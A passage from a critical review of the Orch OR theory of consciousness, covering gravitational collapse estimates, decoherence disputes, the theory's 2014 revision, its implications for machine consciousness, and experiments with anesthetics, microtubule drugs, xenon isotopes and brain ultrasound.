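Here τ is the average time before collapse, analogous to the half-life of a radioactive atom. The constant ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. If the arrangements differ only by a shift in position, E_G is the energy needed to pull the two copies apart against their mutual gravity. More displaced mass means a larger E_G and a quicker collapse. By this formula, an isolated electron could stay in superposition for thousands of years, while a cat's superposition would collapse almost instantly.

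Hameroff and Penrose's standard example is a conscious moment of 25 milliseconds, because brain rhythms of about 40 cycles per second tend to accompany consciousness. Dividing ħ by 0.025 seconds gives an E_G of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, roughly a trillionth of the typical thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature. Elsewhere in the review they give 10⁻²⁹ joules for the same case, more than 2,000 times the value their formula gives. They answer the objection that so little energy could not affect a protein by saying that E_G sets the time of the collapse and does not exert a force.

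They estimate that reaching this energy requires about 20 billion tubulins, the protein units of microtubules, to be in superposition together, with their carbon nuclei displaced by roughly a nuclear diameter. The calculation starts from the self-energy of one displaced nucleus, Gm²/a, where G is the gravitational constant, m the mass of the nucleus and a its radius. This is about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules. Treating each tubulin as about 9,000 carbon nuclei gives about 40 billion tubulins, so the published figure is the right order of magnitude.

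Penrose and Hameroff estimate that a neuron contains about a billion tubulins. If one in a thousand takes part, 20,000 neurons would be enough, which fits common estimates of how many neurons are involved in a conscious perception. But Penrose and Hameroff chose the fraction themselves, so the fit is not evidence for the theory.

Nothing in the formula is non-computable. In its present form it makes the moment of collapse random, and adding randomness to a computer would not give it the understanding that Penrose attributes to mathematicians. He expects a deeper theory in which a non-computable rule influences the outcome, and the step from Gödel's theorem to gravity depends on that theory. In 1996 he admitted that it "has yet to be discovered", and that is still the case.

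### From microtubules to experience

Penrose had no candidate site in the brain for these collapses until he met Hameroff, who had argued since the early 1980s that microtubules work as molecular computers. *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules* (Hameroff and Penrose, 1996), in the first volume of Tucson proceedings, presented their joint model, called Orch OR.

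A microtubule is about 25 nanometers wide, and its wall usually consists of 13 columns of tubulin. Hameroff treated each tubulin as a switch with two states. If a neuron's billion tubulins each switched ten million times a second, that one neuron would perform 10¹⁶ operations per second, which matches a conventional estimate for the whole brain. But this would still be computation, and Penrose argued that computation is not enough at any speed. In Orch OR, tubulins can also be in both states at once, and large numbers of them share a single quantum state.

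Objective reduction would happen throughout nature, usually because a superposition becomes entangled with its random surroundings. It is "orchestrated" when signals arriving at a neuron's synapses organize the superposition so that it carries information, and the superposition stays isolated until it reaches the threshold on its own. The tubulins then settle into definite states, which influence whether the neuron fires, and the person has a moment of experience. In the standard version, this happens about 40 times a second.

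Hameroff and Penrose assume the link between objective reduction and experience rather than derive it. They propose that every objective reduction comes with a trace of "proto-conscious" experience, a basic feature of the universe like mass or charge, and that orchestration turns these traces into consciousness with content. In an older idea, discussed by the physicist Eugene Wigner, an observer's consciousness causes the collapse. Orch OR instead identifies consciousness with the collapse.

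Chalmers objected that the hard problem applies here too. If it is puzzling that computation should give rise to experience, it is equally puzzling that quantum events in microtubules should. Chalmers also postulates a basic law, so he cannot fault Penrose and Hameroff for that alone. But his thought experiments give some reason to tie experience to organization, and there is less reason to tie it to quantum collapse. The main attraction of the quantum proposal is that one quantum state spread over many neurons might explain the unity of experience.

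### Colchicine and decoherence

In "Gaps in Penrose's Toilings" (1995), the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland challenged both Penrose's use of Gödel's theorem and the biology. For example, patients stay conscious while taking colchicine, a gout drug that stops microtubules from reassembling, so Grush and Churchland concluded that microtubules cannot be essential to consciousness.

Penrose and Hameroff replied in "What Gaps?" that the criticisms were misleading and in some respects factually wrong. They pointed out that colchicine does not cross from the blood into the brain, and that microtubules in neurons do not go through the cycles of disassembly and reassembly that the drug interrupts. In their 2014 review they added that animals given colchicine directly into the brain suffer severe cognitive impairment and appear to lose consciousness. This answers the objection but only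 weakly supports Orch OR, because microtubules carry supplies to the synapses and a brain would work badly without them on any theory.

Decoherence is a more serious problem. A superposition lasts only while its surroundings carry away no information about which state the system is in, and the brain is warm, wet and full of moving ions. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long a superposition in a microtubule could survive the electrical influence of the nearest ion:

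τ_dec ≈ 4πε₀a³√(mkT) / (Nq²s)

In this formula, a is the distance to the ion, m its mass, kT the thermal energy, N the number of electron charges in superposition, q the charge of one electron, s the distance between the superposed positions, and ε₀ the electric constant. Tegmark imagined a kink of about 1,000 charges traveling along the microtubule, in a superposition of two positions more than 24 nanometers apart, with the nearest ion 26 nanometers away. The result is about 10⁻¹³ seconds, some 250 billion times shorter than 25 milliseconds.

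In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (2002), Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński objected that no existing theory put such kinks in superposition. They reduced the separation to the size of an atomic nucleus, which makes the time about ten million times longer. They also replaced the net charge with tubulin's electric dipole, the imbalance between its positive and negative ends, and allowed for the way water inside the cell weakens electric forces. Together these three changes give a time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. Jack Tuszyński, a physicist, thanked the Center for Consciousness Studies for supporting his research.

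This is a huge increase, but the time is still 250 to 2,500 times shorter than 25 milliseconds. Hagan and colleagues closed the gap by also assuming that a gel of the protein actin and layers of ordered water shield whole bundles of microtubules. The 2014 review quotes their result as 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ seconds, ten times longer than the figure they calculated without the gel.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Decoherence time | Compared with 25 ms |
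|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | 1,000 charges, more than 24 nm apart | 10⁻¹³ s | 250 billion times too short |
| Hagan and colleagues | Tubulin dipole, nuclear-scale separation | 10⁻⁵–10⁻⁴ s | 250–2,500 times too short |
| Hagan and colleagues, with shielding | The same, plus actin gel and ordered water | 10⁻²–10⁻¹ s | From 2.5 times too short to 4 times longer |

The later paper *Quantum Models of Mind* used tubulin's dipole but kept distances on Tegmark's scale, and calculated a decoherence time of about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. The dispute is therefore mostly about the separation. Hagan and colleagues are right that shifting a nucleus by its own width barely disturbs its surroundings. But ions respond to electric charge, and in the 2014 version of the theory the nuclei shift because electrons move about a nanometer, some 400,000 times farther. Using that distance in the 2002 formula would reduce the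 time to less than a billionth of a second. The 2002 figure also appears to use the dipole of a single tubulin, although Orch OR needs billions of tubulins in one shared state, which would decohere faster.

Hagan and colleagues rightly objected that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions shorter-lived as the surroundings get colder, the opposite of what physicists find. But their own estimate comes from a modified version of the formula that has the same defect, so neither estimate deserves much confidence. *Experimental motivation and empirical consistency in minimal no-collapse quantum mechanics* treats rapid decoherence as much better established for whole neurons than for microtubules. Hagan and colleagues accept it for neurons, since Orch OR does not put neurons in a superposition of firing and resting.

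Tegmark also argued that even a well-isolated quantum process would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons. Orch OR's answer is that microtubules alternate between isolated quantum phases and ordinary phases in which they exchange signals with the rest of the cell.

### The 2014 revision

In their 2014 review, Hameroff and Penrose no longer tied the length of a conscious moment to that of a single superposition. They suggested that consciousness follows the slow beat that two quantum vibrations of nearly equal frequency produce, like the beat between two slightly mistuned strings. Frequencies of 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz, for example, produce a beat of 40 cycles per second. A superposition might then need to last only a ten-millionth of a second, which is within even the 2002 estimate without the gel. They now called the actin gel a moot point, citing experiments that they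 took as evidence of quantum effects in warm microtubules.

The shorter τ requires a larger E_G and therefore far more tubulin in superposition. Penrose and Hameroff put the amount at about 10¹⁸ tubulins in a billion neurons, or one percent of the brain. This is tens of millions of times more than the earlier version required. At a billion tubulins per neuron, it includes every tubulin in those neurons, whereas the earlier version needed one in a thousand.

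Hameroff and Penrose also changed their account of what tubulins do. Early papers had described them as switching between two shapes. The chemist Laura McKemmish and colleagues objected that driving these changes throughout the brain would take too much energy and produce too much heat. Hameroff and Penrose agreed, and called their early illustrations "admittedly, though unintentionally, misleading". In the revised model, tubulin's states depend on electric dipoles or, as they preferred, on the magnetism of electron spins. Spins might be better protected from nearby ions, but the 2002 calculation does not cover them because it was for the older, shape-changing model.

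The review also addressed the arrangement of tubulins in the microtubule wall. Orch OR had predicted the more symmetrical "A" lattice, but microtubules from mouse brains are mostly of the "B" type. The review answered that "B" microtubules contain stretches of "A" lattice and that the theory needs only a fraction of microtubules to be suitable. *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019) suggests that such evidence may now be a stronger objection to Orch OR than decoherence, because biologists have come to take quantum effects in living things more seriously.

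*Physics of Life Reviews* published both the review and commentaries on it. In the most hostile commentary, the chemist Jeffrey Reimers, with McKemmish and others, called the revised proposal "not scientifically justified". Hameroff and Penrose defended it in a separate reply. The critics had reason to be impatient, because the review leaves open whether the basic unit of the brain's quantum computing is electric dipoles, electron spins or possibly nuclear spins, which makes the theory hard to refute by calculation.

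### What Orch OR implies for AI

According to this theory, no conventional computer is conscious, however it behaves. Its chips would undergo objective reductions, as all matter does, but these would be random and unrelated to the program. The surgeon in Chalmers's thought experiment could not replace even the first neuron, because a chip that only computes could not do everything the neuron does.

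Penrose goes further than Searle, who allows that a computer might reproduce a person's behavior without having any experience. Penrose denies that it could fully reproduce the behavior, so evidence from AI could count against his view. If machines came to match people at everything, including the discovery of new mathematics, there would be little reason to look for non-computable processes in the brain. The claim that collapses produce experience could survive this, because it concerns the physical events in a system and not its abilities. Under Orch OR, machines could then have every human skill without having any experience.

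Under Orch OR, a quantum computer would be conscious only if it had an organized superposition that involved enough displaced mass and stayed isolated until it collapsed by itself. In an ordinary quantum computer, the superposition ends when someone measures it, and the outcome is random. The theory does not require the device to be alive. Before the theory existed, Hameroff had suggested in his 1987 book *Ultimate Computing* that people might download consciousness into arrays of microtubules.

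To produce a conscious moment of 25 milliseconds, a device built of tubulin would have to hold about four billionths of a gram in superposition. In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose proposed testing objective reduction itself with a ten-micrometer cube of crystal, which has a similar mass, and judged the experiment close to the limit of existing technology.

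## Experiments on microtubules, anesthetics and brain ultrasound

Orch OR makes three claims that experiments could test: large quantum superpositions survive in the microtubules of a living brain, consciousness depends on them, and gravity ends them. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. For example, physicists have reported quantum effects in photosynthesis but have not concluded from them that plants are conscious.

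### Quantum effects in microtubules

The best-known experiments on the first claim use tryptophan, a component of tubulin that absorbs ultraviolet light and then glows. In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2023), Kalra, Benny and colleagues, including Hameroff, measured how far the absorbed energy travels from tryptophan to tryptophan before it is lost. They added a dye that shortens the glow by taking energy from excited tryptophan, and calculated the distance from how much the glow shortened.

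The energy traveled 6.6 nanometers, farther than the standard theory of energy hopping between molecules predicts. The distance fell to 5.6 nanometers with the anesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane, according to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*. All three distances are shorter than a tubulin unit, which is about 8 nanometers long. Kalra and colleagues suggest that the anesthetics change how the protein screens electric forces between tryptophans, an explanation that does not involve consciousness.

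In *Ultraviolet superradiance from mega-networks of tryptophan in biological architectures*, Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2023) studied how large groups of tryptophans emit light together. In superradiance, many molecules share one packet of absorbed energy and release it faster than a single molecule would. Their calculations predicted this for networks of more than 100,000 tryptophans, and experiments confirmed the predicted increase in the share of absorbed light re-emitted as fluorescence. This is good evidence that the molecules emit light collectively. However, a row of ordinary antennas sharing a signal behaves similarly, and spreading one photon's energy over many tryptophans is far less demanding than putting billions of tubulins in superposition.

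The observed times are also too short for the theory. The critical review *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) puts the duration of the energy migration at about 10⁻⁸ seconds, which is 2.5 million times shorter than the 25 milliseconds in the original theory and ten times shorter than the ten-millionth of a second in the 2014 revision. Even this comparison favors the theory, because energy can stay in a microtubule long after any superposition of its possible locations has decayed. Superradiance does not close the gap, because it makes the energy leave sooner.

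Bandyopadhyay's group reports slower effects, namely microtubule vibrations at frequencies from kilohertz to terahertz. Hameroff and Penrose used these reports in their 2014 revision of Orch OR. The group has also reported that stimulating such vibrations in cultured neurons changes when the neurons fire. Ma and Wang consider this important support for a role of microtubules in brain activity, but note that independent researchers still have to establish that the vibrations are stable, reproducible and quantum in the way Orch OR requires. Resonance alone does not show that the vibrations are quantum, because classical objects also resonate.

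### Where anesthetics act

Hameroff's interest in microtubules is closely tied to his work as an anesthesiologist. Anesthetic gases remove consciousness while much of the brain's other activity continues, so finding out where they act might show what consciousness depends on. The gases differ widely in their chemistry, but their strength correlates closely with how well they dissolve in olive oil. This pattern, the Meyer–Overton correlation, suggests that they settle into oily pockets inside proteins. Hameroff believes the pockets where they act to remove consciousness are in tubulin. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* proposes that these pockets can support quantum states, which the anesthetic disrupts.

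In the standard account, anesthetics act mainly at the neuron's membrane. *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals*, a 2026 review, reports that isoflurane mainly strengthens GABA-A receptors, which quiet neurons, and that certain mutations in these receptors weaken the drug's effect. Other proteins also contribute. In *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (2025), researchers changed one building block of a calcium channel so that isoflurane no longer activated it, and the mice became more resistant to the drug. This is strong evidence because the change affected one suspected target and left the animals otherwise normal.

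Michael Wiest, a neuroscientist at Wellesley College, argues that membrane proteins cannot fully explain how anesthetics work. In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (Wiest, 2025), he notes that half a dose of one anesthetic plus half a dose of another works like a full dose, even when the two affect a given ion channel very differently. A 2008 review found no channel or combination of channels that explained such facts, and it did not rule out microtubules. Wiest also cites computer models in which an anesthetic's effect on tubulin predicts the drug's strength. But any protein with suitable oily pockets might give a similar result, so the models show only that tubulin is a possible target. Wiest accepts that GABA receptors contribute to anesthesia.

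### Microtubule drugs in rats and mice

If anesthetics work by disturbing microtubules, a drug that stabilizes microtubules might delay their effect. Wiest's laboratory tested this in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers exposed eight male rats to 4 percent isoflurane and timed how long each took to lose the righting reflex, the ability to get back on its feet when turned over. Each rat had three to six sessions before an injection of epothilone B, a stabilizer that reaches the brain, and eight to eleven afterward. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug. After receiving it, the rats lost the reflex an average of 69 seconds later (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds).

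The main weakness is that the drug sessions always came last, and rats can develop a tolerance to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues calculated that tolerance might add about 40 seconds, which is too little to explain 69 seconds. But when they left out eight outlying measurements, the interval dropped to 13 to 43 seconds, and a 40-second effect from tolerance could account for nearly all of it.

Four other rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds, but over a longer period, about 70 days. In a later series with more frequent sessions, these rats slowed by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as the treated rats after their injection. The drug may have had an effect, but showing this would require a group of rats given only dummy injections and tested on the same schedule.

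A team at Massachusetts General Hospital did use separate control groups in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice* (Li, You et al., 2025). The team gave male mice one of three microtubule drugs for two to five weeks, then raised the isoflurane concentration in steps and estimated the level at which half the mice lost the righting reflex.

| Drug | Effect on microtubules | Animals treated | Result with isoflurane |
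|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone B | Stabilizes | 8 rats | 69 seconds slower to lose the reflex |
| Epothilone D | Stabilizes | 12 mice | More sensitive: 0.75% needed, against 0.97% in controls |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilizes | 11 mice | Slightly less sensitive: 1.05%, against 0.98% |
| Vinblastine | Destabilizes | 11 mice | More sensitive: 0.74%, against 0.98% |

Epothilone D, a close relative of the drug in the rat study, had the opposite effect to the one the hypothesis predicted. It acted like vinblastine, which breaks down microtubules. Wiest and Puniani (2025) nevertheless wrote in *Conscious active inference II* that the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" that microtubule drugs interact with isoflurane, and Ma and Wang called it a broad replication. The results do support some interaction, but they count against the more specific prediction that stabilizers protect against anesthesia.

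The two studies differ in species, drug and length of treatment, so the mouse result does not refute the rat result. The mouse study also has weaknesses, because the control mice received plain saline without the solvents in some of the drug injections, and because paclitaxel and vinblastine barely enter the brain.

Evidence from surgery is also mixed. Breast cancer patients who had taken taxanes, the family of stabilizers that includes paclitaxel, had a larger rise in blood pressure at the first cut and needed more opioids than other patients, but they did not need more anesthetic. As with colchicine, even a clear effect of these drugs would fit ordinary neuroscience too. Khan and colleagues accept that their result may be consistent with conventional theories.

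### Xenon and nuclear spin

Xenon is an anesthetic gas with several stable isotopes, which have nearly identical chemistry. The nuclei of some isotopes have spin, a quantum property that makes them act like tiny magnets. In *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice* (2018), researchers randomly divided 80 male mice among four isotopes. The concentration at which half the mice lost the righting reflex was 70 and 72 percent for the two isotopes without spin, and 99 and 105 percent for the two with spin. The mice also received isoflurane, another anesthetic, so the researchers extrapolated these figures to xenon alone, which is why one exceeds 100 percent.

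Ordinary chemistry does not easily explain a difference this large. In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (2024), Neven and colleagues argue that the isotopes' slightly different masses are unlikely to cause it, but they treat the finding as unconfirmed. *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* (2021) offers an explanation in which nuclear spin alters chemical reactions between molecules that each have an unpaired electron. This would be a quantum effect on anesthesia, but it requires neither microtubules nor gravitational collapse, so the isotope finding does not point to microtubules even if it holds up.

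### The search for gravitational collapse

Physicists have tested the third claim without using brains. In Diósi's version of gravity-related collapse, the process constantly jostles particles, which makes electric charges give off faint radiation. *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, 2021) reports a search for this radiation with a germanium detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where rock blocks most cosmic rays. Diósi was on the team.

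The theory spreads each particle's mass over a width called R₀, and a smaller R₀ means more radiation. Penrose had suggested using the actual spread of a nucleus's position, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹² meters in the cooled germanium. At that width, the formula in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) gives more than 100,000 expected events in the roughly 62 days of measurement. The detector recorded 576, and known background sources accounted for about 506. R₀ must therefore be at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ meters, about eleven times the suggested value. XENONnT, a dark-matter detector, has since raised the minimum to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ meters.

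Derakhshani, Diósi and colleagues applied the Gran Sasso result to Orch OR in 2022 and concluded that the theory is highly implausible if it relies on this version of collapse. A rough calculation shows why. Hameroff and Penrose's standard estimate treats a carbon nucleus as a sharp ball with a radius of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ meters, some 20,000 times smaller than the Gran Sasso minimum. If the mass of the nucleus is instead spread over R₀, shifting it by a small distance d gives a gravitational self-energy of roughly

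E ≈ Gm²d² / R₀³

For a shift of one nuclear diameter, this is about two trillion times less than in the standard estimate. A 25-millisecond collapse would then require at least 10²³ tubulins, more than a thousand times the number in a human brain. Larger shifts would require fewer tubulins but also speed up decoherence.

This result does not refute Penrose's own version. *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* (2023) accepts that the experiment refutes one variant of Orch OR, but objects that Hameroff and Penrose never held that variant. Curceanu and colleagues, again including Diósi, agree that Penrose's formula "was not tested at all". The formula gives how long a superposition lasts but does not describe how it collapses, so it predicts no radiation.

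This leaves Penrose's proposal untested. Penrose and three other physicists suggested putting a tiny mirror in two places at once to see how long the superposition lasts, but isolating the mirror well enough remains very difficult. Even if experiments rule out Penrose's theory of collapse, the search for a quantum theory of consciousness might continue, since Wiest and Puniani say they could adopt another theory of collapse.

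### Ultrasound and mood

Ultrasound consists of mechanical vibrations, often at millions of cycles per second. Bandyopadhyay's group reports microtubule resonances in the same range, and Hameroff proposed that ultrasound might affect mental states through these resonances. In a double-blind 2013 pilot study, Hameroff and colleagues applied an ordinary 8-megahertz imaging device for 15 seconds to the heads of 31 patients with chronic pain. Each patient also had a sham treatment. The patients reported better mood 10 and 40 minutes after the real treatment than after the sham, but only a slight change in pain.

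Sanguinetti, Hameroff and colleagues followed this in 2020 with a double-blind study of healthy volunteers. They aimed 30 seconds of focused ultrasound at 0.5 megahertz at the right prefrontal cortex, an area involved in regulating emotion, and mood improved compared with a sham treatment. In a second experiment, brain scans after two minutes of ultrasound showed weaker connections within networks related to mood.

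Later trials at the university tested ultrasound in people with depression. In a small double-blind trial by Reznik and colleagues (2020), five ultrasound sessions reduced worry among depressed students but had no clear effect on their depression. Schachtner and colleagues (2025) reported that depression eased in 20 patients, but their trial had no control group, so they could not separate the effect of ultrasound from patients' expectations or natural recovery.

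These studies may lead to a useful treatment, but they do not test Orch OR. Ultrasound pushes on membranes and can open ion channels, so conventional neuroscience also predicts that it could change brain activity and mood. To test Orch OR, researchers would need to look for an effect that appears only at the resonant frequencies of microtubules, or that disappears when they alter only the microtubules. Mood improved in both the 2013 and 2020 studies, even though their ultrasound frequencies differed by a factor of 16, so the results show no sign of a sharp resonance.

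### Wiest's case and the next tests

Wiest's 2025 article appeared in *Neuroscience of Consciousness*, the journal of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, so the theory still receives attention outside the Tucson conferences. The introduction to his popular version, *Penrose's theory of consciousness supported by new quantum evidence*, says that the idea "remains fringe". Wiest bases his case on the anesthetic studies, the quantum effects in microtubules, and experiments in which Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez scanned people's brains with an unusual form of MRI.

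Kerskens and López Pérez detected a signal that followed the heartbeat, weakened in sleep and correlated with short-term memory. They took it as a sign of quantum entanglement in the brain. Wiest says that Warren disputed this interpretation but offered no classical explanation of the signal. Ma and Wang, however, report that Warren did suggest ordinary causes, including blood flow and the brain's pulsing with each heartbeat. Ma and Wang also found no independent replication. Because the signal comes from hydrogen nuclei in water, linking it to microtubules requires a further assumption.

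Ma and Wang conclude that no quantum theory of consciousness yet meets their standards for physical feasibility, explanation and testing. For Orch OR, they recommend measuring whether stronger anesthetics suppress quantum signals in microtubules at proportionally lower doses, a pattern so far shown only in computer models. That measurement would be a better test than the energy-migration experiment, which used two anesthetics, but it would also need to include substances that bind to tubulin without causing anesthesia. If those substances suppressed the signals equally well, the signals would have little to do with consciousness.

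Researchers are also looking for quantum effects in nervous systems more generally. Scientific American's *Experiments Prepare to Test Whether Consciousness Arises from Quantum Weirdness* describes work, funded by the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation, on fruit flies and brain organoids (lentil-sized clusters of neurons). A positive result would support Orch OR only if researchers could trace it to microtubules. Khan and colleagues suggest a more direct test, shining light on the brains of living animals to look for a microtubule vibration that shifts or weakens under anesthesia. Finding one would link microtubules to the loss of consciousness in a living brain, but researchers would still have to show that the vibration was quantum and that gravity ended it.
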